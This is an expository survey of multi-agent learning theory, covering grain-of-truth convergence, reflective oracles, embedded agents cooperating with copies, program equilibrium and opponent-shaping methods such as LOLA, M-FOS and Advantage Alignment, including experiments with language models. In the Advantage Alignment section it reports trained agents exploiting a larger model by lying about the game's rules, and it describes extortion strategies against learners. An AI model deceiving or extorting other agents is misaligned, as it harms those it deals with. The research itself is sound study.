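5. Each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

An agent has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability to the policies that the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer require a slightly weaker condition, that any event with positive probability under the agents' actual policies also has positive probability under each agent's beliefs.

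A "policy" here includes the partner's learning rule, so the theorem doesn't require anyone's behaviour to be stationary.

The first step of the proof is that, with a grain of truth, an agent's forecasts of future play converge to the true probabilities. The prior limits how wrong the forecasts can be along the way. Suppose the partner's policy is deterministic and the agent gave it a prior probability of 1/1,000. The product of the probabilities that the agent assigns to the partner's actual actions can then never fall below 1/1,000. Since ½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024, the agent can give the partner's actual next action a probability of ½ or less in at most nine rounds of the infinite game.

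The second step shows that correct predictions lead to equilibrium. The agents' beliefs may still be wrong about situations that never arise, as with the two unconditional cooperators who each believed that the other was playing grim trigger. But if we replace each cooperator's policy with the one its partner imagines, we get two grim-trigger players, who are in equilibrium and take the same actions as the cooperators. Kalai and Lehrer showed that such a replacement works in general under their premises. From some round onwards, the agents' play is therefore as close as we like to the play of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a tiny amount by changing only its own policy.

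The equilibrium need not be good. In the version of the matching game where A yields 10 and B yields 2, the agents will play B forever, and predict each other perfectly, if each starts out nearly certain that the other always plays B.

The second step also depends on agents knowing their own payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that must learn its rewards and believes that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic. It never tries anything else, so it never finds out that it is wrong. Its policy may be far from a best response even though it correctly predicts everything it sees.

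### Why a grain of truth is hard to secure

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the fifth premise with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both agents consider only policies that cooperate until some round t or until the partner defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. Grim trigger is the case where t is infinite. A best response to any mixture of these policies is also a policy of this kind. Once either agent has defected, the partner will keep defecting, so the agent should too. Before that, the agent only has to decide when to stop cooperating. Both agents therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

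This fails once the list includes tit-for-tat. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, the discount factor is 0.6, and agent 1 is almost certain that it faces tit-for-tat. Its best response is to alternate, starting with defection. Agent 2 is almost certain that it faces grim trigger, so it cooperates in round 1. It then sees agent 1 defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2. Tit-for-tat would have cooperated first, and none of the other policies on the list ever cooperates again after defecting. Every policy that agent 2 considered now has a probability of zero, so it can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

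Agent 2 could add the alternating policy to its list, but this would change its beliefs and perhaps its best response, and the new best response might be missing from agent 1's list. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, the agents need a list that contains the best responses to beliefs over that list. A list of all policies would contain them, but there are uncountably many policies, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many. The computable policies are countable, but Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. If an agent considers every computable policy, its own policy is therefore generally not computable, and so not on its list.

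John Nachbar proved in 1997 that the problem isn't just a matter of finding the right list. In many two-player repeated games, three reasonable requirements conflict:

- **Learning.** Each agent learns to predict the other whenever both use policies from the lists.
- **Variety.** If a list contains a policy, it also contains simple variations on it, and the two agents' lists are similar.
- **Consistency.** Each agent's own best response is among the policies that its partner considers.

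Matching pennies shows why. Agent 1 wins a round if the two actions match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. Suppose agent 1's policy is deterministic and appears on agent 2's list. By the variety requirement, agent 1's list then includes an opponent that works out agent 1's next action and does the opposite. Agent 1 would lose every round against this opponent. But by the learning requirement, agent 1 would learn to predict this opponent's actions and would then win. This contradiction means agent 1's best response can't be on agent 2's list. The prisoner's dilemma example above avoids the conflict only because its list has so little variety.

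Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 result assumes that agents are uncertain about each other's payoffs, but it doesn't require varied lists. Their agents play a game like matching pennies in which a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, changes each payoff. Each agent knows only its own payoffs and maximises its expected discounted return given its predictions. Foster and Young proved that at least one agent then fails to learn to predict the other, even approximately, whatever learning rule it uses.

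The reason is easiest to see if the agents care only about the current round. In equilibrium both would have to randomise, and an agent has a reason to randomise only if its two actions are worth exactly the same. That requires its opponent to choose exactly the right probabilities without knowing the agent's payoffs, and the chance of this is zero. Each agent therefore has a strictly better action and takes it. An opponent that could predict this would exploit it, and the agent would then want to switch.

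### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large class of policies that contains its own best responses. It consists of every policy that a program can carry out using coin tosses and a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may use the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. It also has some freedom in how it answers if T might never finish.

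Allowing the oracle to answer at random when the probability is exactly ½ prevents a paradox. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above ½, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

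An agent can use the oracle to choose a best response. Suppose that its expected returns, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are V(A) and V(B). It writes a program that outputs A with probability

½ × [V(A) − V(B) + 1]

and asks the oracle whether this is more than ½. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, the oracle says yes, and the agent plays A. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is a best response. Ordinary calculation could not handle this last case, because no finite number of decimal places proves that two values are exactly equal.

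The best response is therefore also a program with access to the oracle and belongs to the class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that a Bayesian agent whose prior covers this class has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 work had not fully proved that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold, so they supplied the proof. If all agents use a suitable prior over the whole class and play their best responses, their play in any computable repeated game approaches that of a Nash equilibrium. This includes matching pennies, where both agents must randomise. The oracle's random answers also prevent the contradiction in Nachbar's argument. An opponent can still ask what agent 1 will do and play the opposite, but if agent 1 plays each action with probability exactly ½, the answer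 doesn't help the opponent.

Foster and Young's theorem still holds. Wyeth and colleagues' result requires a payoff table that a program can compute, and a table drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being computable.

A Bayesian agent that doesn't know the game may avoid actions that seem dangerous and never learn enough about it. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. The agents then explore enough that, in any computable game, the probability that each agent's policy is close to a best response approaches 1.

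The oracle itself is not computable. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. The program answers the first k questions to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ and checks the answers by running the programs involved for k steps. It then extends the answers to the next question. The program can never determine how close its current guess is to the final answer.

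All agents must also use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this a form of "precomputed consistency", because the oracle's answers already contain a solution to the problem of mutual prediction. Agents from separate designers would first have to agree on an oracle, which is itself a coordination problem.

### An agent's own choice as evidence

The agents described so far treat their own policy as separate from the world they predict. Meulemans and colleagues study "embedded" agents, which predict their own actions as well. Such an agent has beliefs over whole universes. Each universe λ gives probabilities both for the agent's actions and for what it observes. After history h, if the agent takes action a, it expects to observe e with probability

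sum over λ of w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

where w is the probability that it assigns to each universe. For an ordinary Bayesian agent, the weights would depend only on h. For an embedded agent, they also depend on a, so its own choice is evidence about which universe it is in. This matters if its partner might work the same way, as two AI agents built on the same base model might.

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner it knows to be an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In every universe the agent considers possible, both copies do the same thing. The agent cooperates because it expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

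If the agent isn't sure, let c be the probability that its partner is a copy, and q the probability that an independent partner would cooperate. Its expected payoffs are

cooperate: 2c + 2(1 − c)q

defect: c + (1 − c)(1 + 2q)

The first minus the second is 2c − 1. The agent therefore cooperates if c is more than one half, whatever q is.

Two copies can also discover that they are copies. Suppose they play repeatedly but care only about the current round, and each starts with a probability α of 10% that the other is a copy. If the partner is independent, its policy comes from the same prior. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the partner is a copy is

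c = α / [α + (1 − α)mₖ]

where mₖ is the prior probability that a policy would have defected in all k rounds. The probability c rises because the copy hypothesis needs only one policy that fits the record, whereas two independent agents would need two. For example, let mₖ be 5% plus 95% × ½ᵏ:

| Round | Probability of an independent partner defecting so far | Probability that the partner is a copy | Both agents' action |
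|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | Defect |
| 2 | 52.5% | 17.5% | Defect |
| 3 | 28.8% | 27.9% | Defect |
| 4 | 16.9% | 39.7% | Defect |
| 5 | 10.9% | 50.4% | Cooperate |

From round 5 onwards, both cooperate. If α were below about 4.8%, they would defect forever instead, because 5% of policies always defect and mutual defection could never raise c above one half. The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents.

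### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**, each agent's policy is a best response to its own model of the universe, treating its own action as evidence, and the model correctly predicts everything that happens in play. In an **embedded equilibrium**, the agents also share an externally given distribution over the allowed universes, which determines what an action no one takes would imply about the other agents.

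The distribution is necessary because an agent that always cooperates gives defection a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't condition on an event with zero probability. One solution is to suppose that both copies cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and then let ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, an agent that defects knows that its copy defects too. In the limit, defecting is therefore worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If the distribution instead held the partner's policy fixed, as in a Nash equilibrium, defecting would be worth 3, and mutual cooperation would not be an equilibrium.

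Meulemans and colleagues proved a counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In repeated games, embedded agents with a grain of truth approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided their beliefs don't rule out any finite history. If they all have the same beliefs, their play also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. The subjective version is a very weak requirement when agents have to learn their own rewards, because any combination of deterministic policies then satisfies it under some set of beliefs, such as beliefs that every alternative would be catastrophic. The same is true of ordinary subjective equilibria.

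These agents are also not computable. Any practical approximation, such as a neural network, will probably lack a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the benefit would remain in that case.

### The causal objection

An agent that follows causal decision theory would defect even against an exact copy of itself, a conclusion that the philosopher David Lewis defended in 1979. The agent's choice doesn't affect its copy's choice, and whatever the copy does, defecting earns the agent 1 more than cooperating. Cooperating would only give the agent evidence that its copy cooperates too.

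Meulemans and colleagues reply that the decision is part of how the universe unfolds, whereas this argument treats it as an intervention from outside. The copies can't act differently from each other, so two of the game's four outcomes can't happen. An agent that ignores this predicts its partner less accurately and earns 1 instead of 2.

When comparing two actions, the causal theorist holds the partner's action fixed, while Meulemans and colleagues hold fixed the fact that both agents run the same program. The higher payoff doesn't settle which comparison is right, because a causal theorist can accept that cooperative copies earn more and still maintain that each would have earned even more by defecting. The reply is strongest for exact copies. For agents that are merely similar, its strength depends on how strongly their choices are correlated, and an agent that overestimates the correlation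 will cooperate with partners that exploit it.

Behaviour alone may not reveal how an agent reasons. Meulemans and colleagues construct an ordinary Bayesian agent that assigns some probability to its environment copying its actions. This agent learns to cooperate with its twin under the same condition on α as the embedded agent, but it does so because it wrongly believes that its choice causes its twin's.

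### Reading the partner's code

Agents that can read each other's policies don't have to infer them. In Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code as input and then chooses an action. The players still choose simultaneously, but the code specifies what a program would do even in situations that have never arisen, which a record of past actions does not.

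This makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma that the agents play only once. Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". With the payoffs used in earlier sections, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The program's weakness is that it also defects against a program that does the same thing but has different variable names.

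FairBot, which Mihály Bárász and colleagues described in 2014, bases its choice on what the other program does instead of how it is written. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's action depends on a proof about the other's, which seems to recreate the original regress. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains why. Let P be the statement that they both cooperate. If P has a proof, both find it and cooperate, so P is true. The proof system can prove this conditional, and Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Both FairBots therefore find a proof and cooperate. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof and defects.

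However, no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, and most learning agents use neural networks, whose weights are hard for another agent to interpret. Two networks can also behave identically with completely different weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* therefore represents policies as readable code and uses a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to interpret it. The model receives the partner's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using error messages and records of play. The two agents take turns, so each writes its response while the other's program stays fixed.

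In three matrix games with a common payoff, the agents quickly reached the best joint action. In one of these games, both agents get 11 for the best joint action but −30 if only one of them switches to a particular other action. The prompt also includes information about the game, so the results don't separate the benefit of reading the partner's code from the benefit of knowing the game.

The agents did less well in a version of foraging where both agents are needed to lift each item. Some episodes came close to the best known score of about 0.55, but the average fluctuated and fell late in training. The algorithm then returned the programs from step 16, which had the highest recorded score.

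The finished programs don't read each other's code while they play, so the experiment avoids the regress mainly by having the agents alternate, each responding to a program that is already written. If the partner later revises its program, the response may be out of date.

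## Anticipating and influencing how another agent learns

An agent that knows both its partner's current policy and its partner's learning rule can predict how its own behaviour will change that policy. Suppose the partner currently cooperates in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the partner's policy is fixed, the agent does best to defect every time. But if the partner learns from its rewards, it will soon stop cooperating with a defector, so the agent may earn more by rewarding cooperation.

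Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent uses this influence deliberately. In an early example, the agent in Fudenberg and Kreps's game played top until its partner's counts favoured right. The methods below shape partners that learn by reinforcement.

### Differentiating through the partner's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected returns, and suppose that each policy has a single adjustable parameter, θ₁ or θ₂. An ordinary policy-gradient learner treats θ₂ as fixed and moves θ₁ in the direction ∂V₁/∂θ₁. A LOLA agent reasons further:

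1. It assumes that its partner is about to take one ordinary learning step, Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the partner's step size.
2. It considers its own return after that step. If the step is small, this is about V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
3. It asks how this quantity changes with θ₁. The partner's step also depends on θ₁, so the derivative has three terms:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ + η · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

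The first term is the one an ordinary learner uses. The second adjusts for the partner's upcoming policy change. The third measures the agent's influence by multiplying the effect of θ₁ on the partner's step by the value of that step to the agent. Foerster and colleagues left out the second term and used the sum of the first and third.

For example, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability x if its partner has just cooperated, and never after a defection. Agent 2 cooperates with probability y whatever has happened. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects), their average returns after the first round are

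V₁ = 1 + 4y − xy − xy²

V₂ = 1 − y + 4xy − xy²

When x and y are both ½ and η is 0.2, the first term is −0.75, because returning a favour lowers agent 1's payoff in the current round. An ordinary learner therefore lowers x, and once x is low enough, agent 2 learns to defect as well. The third term is 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8, because a higher x makes agent 2 learn to cooperate faster. A LOLA agent adds these two terms, gets 1.05, and raises x.

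The second term is −0.2. An agent that used only the first two terms would get −0.95 and lower x even faster than the ordinary learner. It would correctly predict that its partner is about to cooperate more, but ignore its own part in causing that. Zhang and Lesser proposed a method of this kind in 2010.

### LOLA against ordinary learners

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and, if only one agent defects, 0 to the defector and −3 to the cooperator. The agents could remember only the previous joint action. The table shows their average rewards per round, with the row agent's first.

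| | Ordinary learner | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

An agent earns more by using LOLA, whichever method its partner uses. Across 50 training runs, the play of paired LOLA agents was consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised to see tit-for-tat emerge.

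These agents used exact derivatives, which requires access to the partner's parameters and rewards. In the Coin Game, agents collect red and blue coins on a grid, and when one takes a coin of its partner's colour, the partner loses two points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, while LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when each had to estimate its partner's policy from past actions.

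### When both agents expect an ordinary learner

Each LOLA agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, so when two of them train together, both are wrong. One can define a second-order LOLA agent that expects a LOLA agent, a third-order one that expects a second-order one, and so on, but this leads back to the regress of mutual prediction. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, showed that the sequence of updates may not settle. They used the Tandem game, in which agent 1 chooses a number x, agent 2 chooses y, and they try to minimise the losses

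L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Starting from x = y = 0 with a step size of 1, an ordinary learner raises its number by 2. First-, second- and third-order LOLA raise it by 6, 14 and 30, respectively.

Willi and colleagues call a pair of update rules consistent if each is the correct gradient step given the step the other agent will actually take. Their method, COLA, trains neural networks to meet this condition for both agents without computing successively higher-order updates. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that used COLA with a large step size came close to the best total payoff, with noisy policies similar to tit-for-tat. With a small step size, all the methods tested, including COLA and LOLA, led to mutual defection.

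Consistency did not remove a second problem, which Willi and colleagues call arrogance. In the Tandem game, neither agent can gain by changing its number alone when x + y = 1. But two LOLA agents each raise their number, expecting the other to compensate by lowering its own. With η = 0.1, they settle at x + y = 1.25, which raises their average loss from 0 to about 0.31. Researchers had attributed this to LOLA's mistaken model of its partner, but Willi and colleagues proved that consistent update rules can also have such stable points.

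In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that two LOLA agents averaged −86 in this game, because each went straight to make the other swerve. Stable opponent shaping, a 2019 method, combines LOLA with a more stable update that has convergence guarantees, as *LOQA* (2024) explains, but it still assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner.

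### Treating the partner's learning as a longer game

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, needs no formula for the partner's learning rule. It plays a longer game in which each step is an entire repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each step, the partner updates its policy as usual, and M-FOS chooses its own next policy. M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over 100 steps, so it can give up reward early to make its partner more cooperative later.

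With the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against an ordinary learner, which averaged −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then switched between defection and a policy close to extortion. The learner adjusted too slowly to stop cooperating in time. M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09.

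Extortion here has a precise meaning, which comes from a 2012 discovery by William Press and Freeman Dyson. An extortion policy ensures that the extortioner gains a fixed multiple of whatever its partner gains over mutual defection. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, one such policy cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
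| Only the partner defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A partner that always defects ends up averaging 1 per round. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the extortioner averages 3.73. The partner gains 0.91 by cooperating, and the extortioner gains three times as much. A partner that maximises only its own reward therefore learns to cooperate on unfair terms.

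When two M-FOS agents train together, each learns independently in the longer game, so that game becomes non-stationary too. Lu and colleagues addressed this by first training M-FOS against ordinary learners, then gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. The resulting pairs averaged −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit ordinary learners but learns to reciprocate when trained against another M-FOS agent.

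### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain this change in three steps.

1. **Extorting ordinary learners pays.** A learning-aware agent discovers extortion when it trains against them, even if it starts by always defecting.
2. **Two extortioners push each other towards cooperation.** Each one's policy rewards the other for cooperating more.
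3. **A mixed population supplies both pressures.** Ordinary learners draw an agent away from mutual defection towards extortion, and other learning-aware agents draw it from extortion towards cooperation.

The extortion policy in the table shows why the second step works. Two agents that both use it keep defecting once they have both defected. If agent 1 cooperates just once, it loses 1 in that round. But the agents then cooperate some of the time before they return to mutual defection, and over that period agent 1 earns on average 4.25 more than if both had kept defecting. Its net gain is 3.25, and its partner's is 9.75. Each agent therefore has a reason to cooperate more often after mutual defection, although this benefits its partner more.

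Meulemans and colleagues tested the account in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact derivatives and 32 random seeds. Mixed groups learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Agents in those groups never see another agent learn during play, so they get no evidence that a policy like tit-for-tat could make a partner more cooperative.

The account also explains why LOLA agents cooperate when no ordinary learners are present. A LOLA agent simulates an ordinary learner that starts from its partner's current policy. If it looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real partner, which is also trying to extort, so both pressures are present. If it looks 20 steps ahead, the simulated learner has moved far from the real partner and only the pressure to extort remains. As predicted, LOLA agents that looked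 far ahead scored poorly with each other. When Meulemans and colleagues later trained an ordinary learner against one of these agents' final policies, the policy extorted it.

Without exact derivatives, an agent has to learn from experience how it influences its partner, and the effect is easy to miss. Suppose the agent plays 100 games in parallel with an ordinary learner, which updates its policy on all of them together. One act of cooperation changes that update by only about a hundredth, but the change affects all 100 of the next games. If the agent evaluates each game separately, it counts all the reward it gives up by cooperating but only a hundredth of the benefit. COALA-PG, a learning rule from Meulemans and colleagues, corrects this by crediting each action with its effect on later rewards in all the games. It doesn't need access to the partner's parameters. In mixed groups, agents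 trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other and extorted ordinary learners, while the same neural network trained with the M-FOS rule defected.

Shaping can also help the agent being shaped. In a simplified version of the game CleanUp, two agents harvest apples, which grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a river. Either agent can freeze the other for a while with a "zap". COALA-PG agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did with partners trained by the other methods, because there were more apples.

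### Inferring who the partner is during play

The methods so far either assume a learning rule or divide agents into those that learn quickly and those that watch them learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without doing either. Their agents were recurrent neural networks that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas and could use the full history of the current game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed policies, which chose actions with randomly drawn probabilities that depended on the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

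Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method that treats the other agents as part of the environment. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict upcoming actions, observations and rewards, and uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead before choosing an action. Across 10 random seeds, agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection in two variations of the experiment:

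- **The agents received information about their partner.** At the start of each game, an agent saw a fixed partner's exact probabilities, or a marker if the partner was a learning agent.
- **The agents trained only with each other.** They never met the random fixed policies.

Agents cooperate more when they know less about their partners, because an agent that doesn't know its partner has to observe how it plays and adjust during the game. The agent is then a kind of ordinary learner within those 100 rounds, even though its network weights don't change until later. Its partner can influence that adjustment by rewarding cooperation, so the partner benefits from learning to extort. The partner has to adjust too, so both agents face the mutual pressure that Meulemans and colleagues described.

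An agent that is given its partner's policy can choose a best response immediately. When a marker identifies its partner as a learning agent, it can use a separate policy that always defects, and the partner gains nothing by trying to change that policy. Agents also have no need to learn how to adjust to different partners when the fixed policies are removed.

Weis and colleagues checked each stage of this explanation separately with PPI agents:

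1. An agent trained only against fixed policies learned to identify its partner and approach a best response within a single game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They then trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative, within games as well as over the course of training.

A2C agents behaved similarly in the first two stages, but in the third, some pairs returned to mutual defection after moving towards cooperation.

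The first variation told agents both whether their partner was learning and, if not, its exact policy. Giving them only the label "fixed" or "learning" would show whether the label is enough to prevent cooperation. Agents would still have to infer each fixed partner's policy, but could keep that skill separate from how they treat learning agents. The second variation also changed the data PPI's network first trained on, from games between fixed policies to random actions. The three-stage experiment is important evidence for the mechanism because it doesn't rely on either comparison.

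### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They used two copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, each of which chose an action by writing a single token. The first copy, the shaper, played five 20-round games in a row against the second, which updated its weights after each game. The shaper had a running count of past joint actions in its prompt and updated its weights only after all five games.

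| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Stag Hunt, both agents get the highest reward by hunting a stag together, but hunting hare is safe. Ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, while the shaper always led its partner to hunt stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's own payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. The shaper then taught its partner to cooperate and cooperated in return, and the partner's average reward rose from 0.10 to 2.86. Whether the shaper exploited its partner or cooperated with it therefore depended on the shaper's own payoffs.

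Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, wanted agents that cooperate but are hard to exploit. They showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy, even where they had initially cooperated. LOLA would be impractical for models of this size because its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment, which changes only how strongly training reinforces each action.

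An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + βγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose an action costs the agent 1 and gains its partner 4. If the game has gone well for the agent, so that the sum times βγ is 0.5, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and training reinforces the action. If the game has gone badly and the figure is −0.5, the total is −3, and training discourages it. The agent thus learns to help partners that have treated it well.

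Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion parameters in three games. In one, two agents simultaneously propose how to divide items that they value differently. In another, called Trust-and-Split, the agents exchange messages about how much coins are worth to each of them, then divide the coins. The table gives average rewards over eight runs, listing the first-named agent's reward first.

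| Pair | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners, but they exploited agents that cooperated unconditionally. In another test, Piche and colleagues trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a fixed partner. The new agents learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent but to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort. They sometimes exploited it by lying about the rules that determined who valued the coins more.

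Training was unreliable, however. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, failed. The method also requires the partner's advantages during training, though not afterward, so it suits a designer who trains both agents.

### Larger groups and separate designers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-player games. Advantage Alignment extends to more players by adding a term for each of the other agents, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes it as suitable for complicated settings with several agents. But in a group, reciprocity is harder to direct at one agent. If one of ten agents overuses a shared resource and the others retaliate by overusing it too, they also punish each other.

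An agent's influence may also be weaker outside these experiments. In most of them, the shaper is the learner's only partner, so it gets the full benefit of any change it causes. A company that trains a model on conversations with thousands of different agents would dilute each agent's influence, and the other agents would share any benefit that remained. Adjustment within a single interaction, as in Weis and colleagues' experiment, avoids this problem because the agent that causes the change is still present to benefit.

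A learner could protect itself from extortion by limiting its regret, as some of the algorithms described earlier do. Always defecting guarantees at least 1 per round in Garcia Segura and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, so such a learner could not keep averaging 0.10. But this kind of regret compares actions while holding the partner's choices fixed, so every act of cooperation counts as a mistake. The learner would therefore end up defecting almost always, even against a partner that would have rewarded cooperation. Tit-for-tat limits its losses to a defector without giving up cooperation, because it takes into account how its partner will respond.

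## Convergence when all agents share one payoff

When all agents receive the same reward, none of them can gain by exploiting another, but they can still fail to coordinate. Research on such teams often reports that learning "converges", which can mean three different things:

1. Play settles, so the agents stop changing what they do.
2. Play settles on an equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.
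3. The equilibrium is optimal, so no other joint action pays more.

The first can hold without the second. Suppose two Q-learners that never explore play the matching game. Agent 1's table holds 6 for A and 4 for B, and agent 2's holds 4 for A and 6 for B, so agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B, and both earn 0. If their learning rate starts at 0.1 and halves after every update, each agent's higher entry falls only from 6 to about 4.9, however long they play. It stays above 4, so neither agent ever changes its action, although either could earn 10 by switching alone. The second can hold without the third, as when both agents keep playing B in the version of the matching game where B pays only 2.

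### Why a shared payoff helps

Suppose the agents change their actions one at a time, and only when the change strictly raises their payoff. With a shared payoff, each change makes everyone better off, so the agents never return to an earlier joint action. Because the number of joint actions is finite, the changes must end, and they can only end at a pure equilibrium.

This argument works for any game with a potential function Φ, which assigns one number to each joint action. When a single agent changes its action, its payoff must change by exactly as much as Φ does:

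uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

In a common-payoff game, the payoff itself is a potential function. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 also has a potential function, which equals 0 if both agents cooperate, 2 if one defects, and 3 if both do. Agents that keep increasing this potential end up in mutual defection, so a high potential doesn't necessarily mean a good outcome. With a shared payoff, the outcome with the highest potential is also the best one, but the agents may stop at a lower local maximum.

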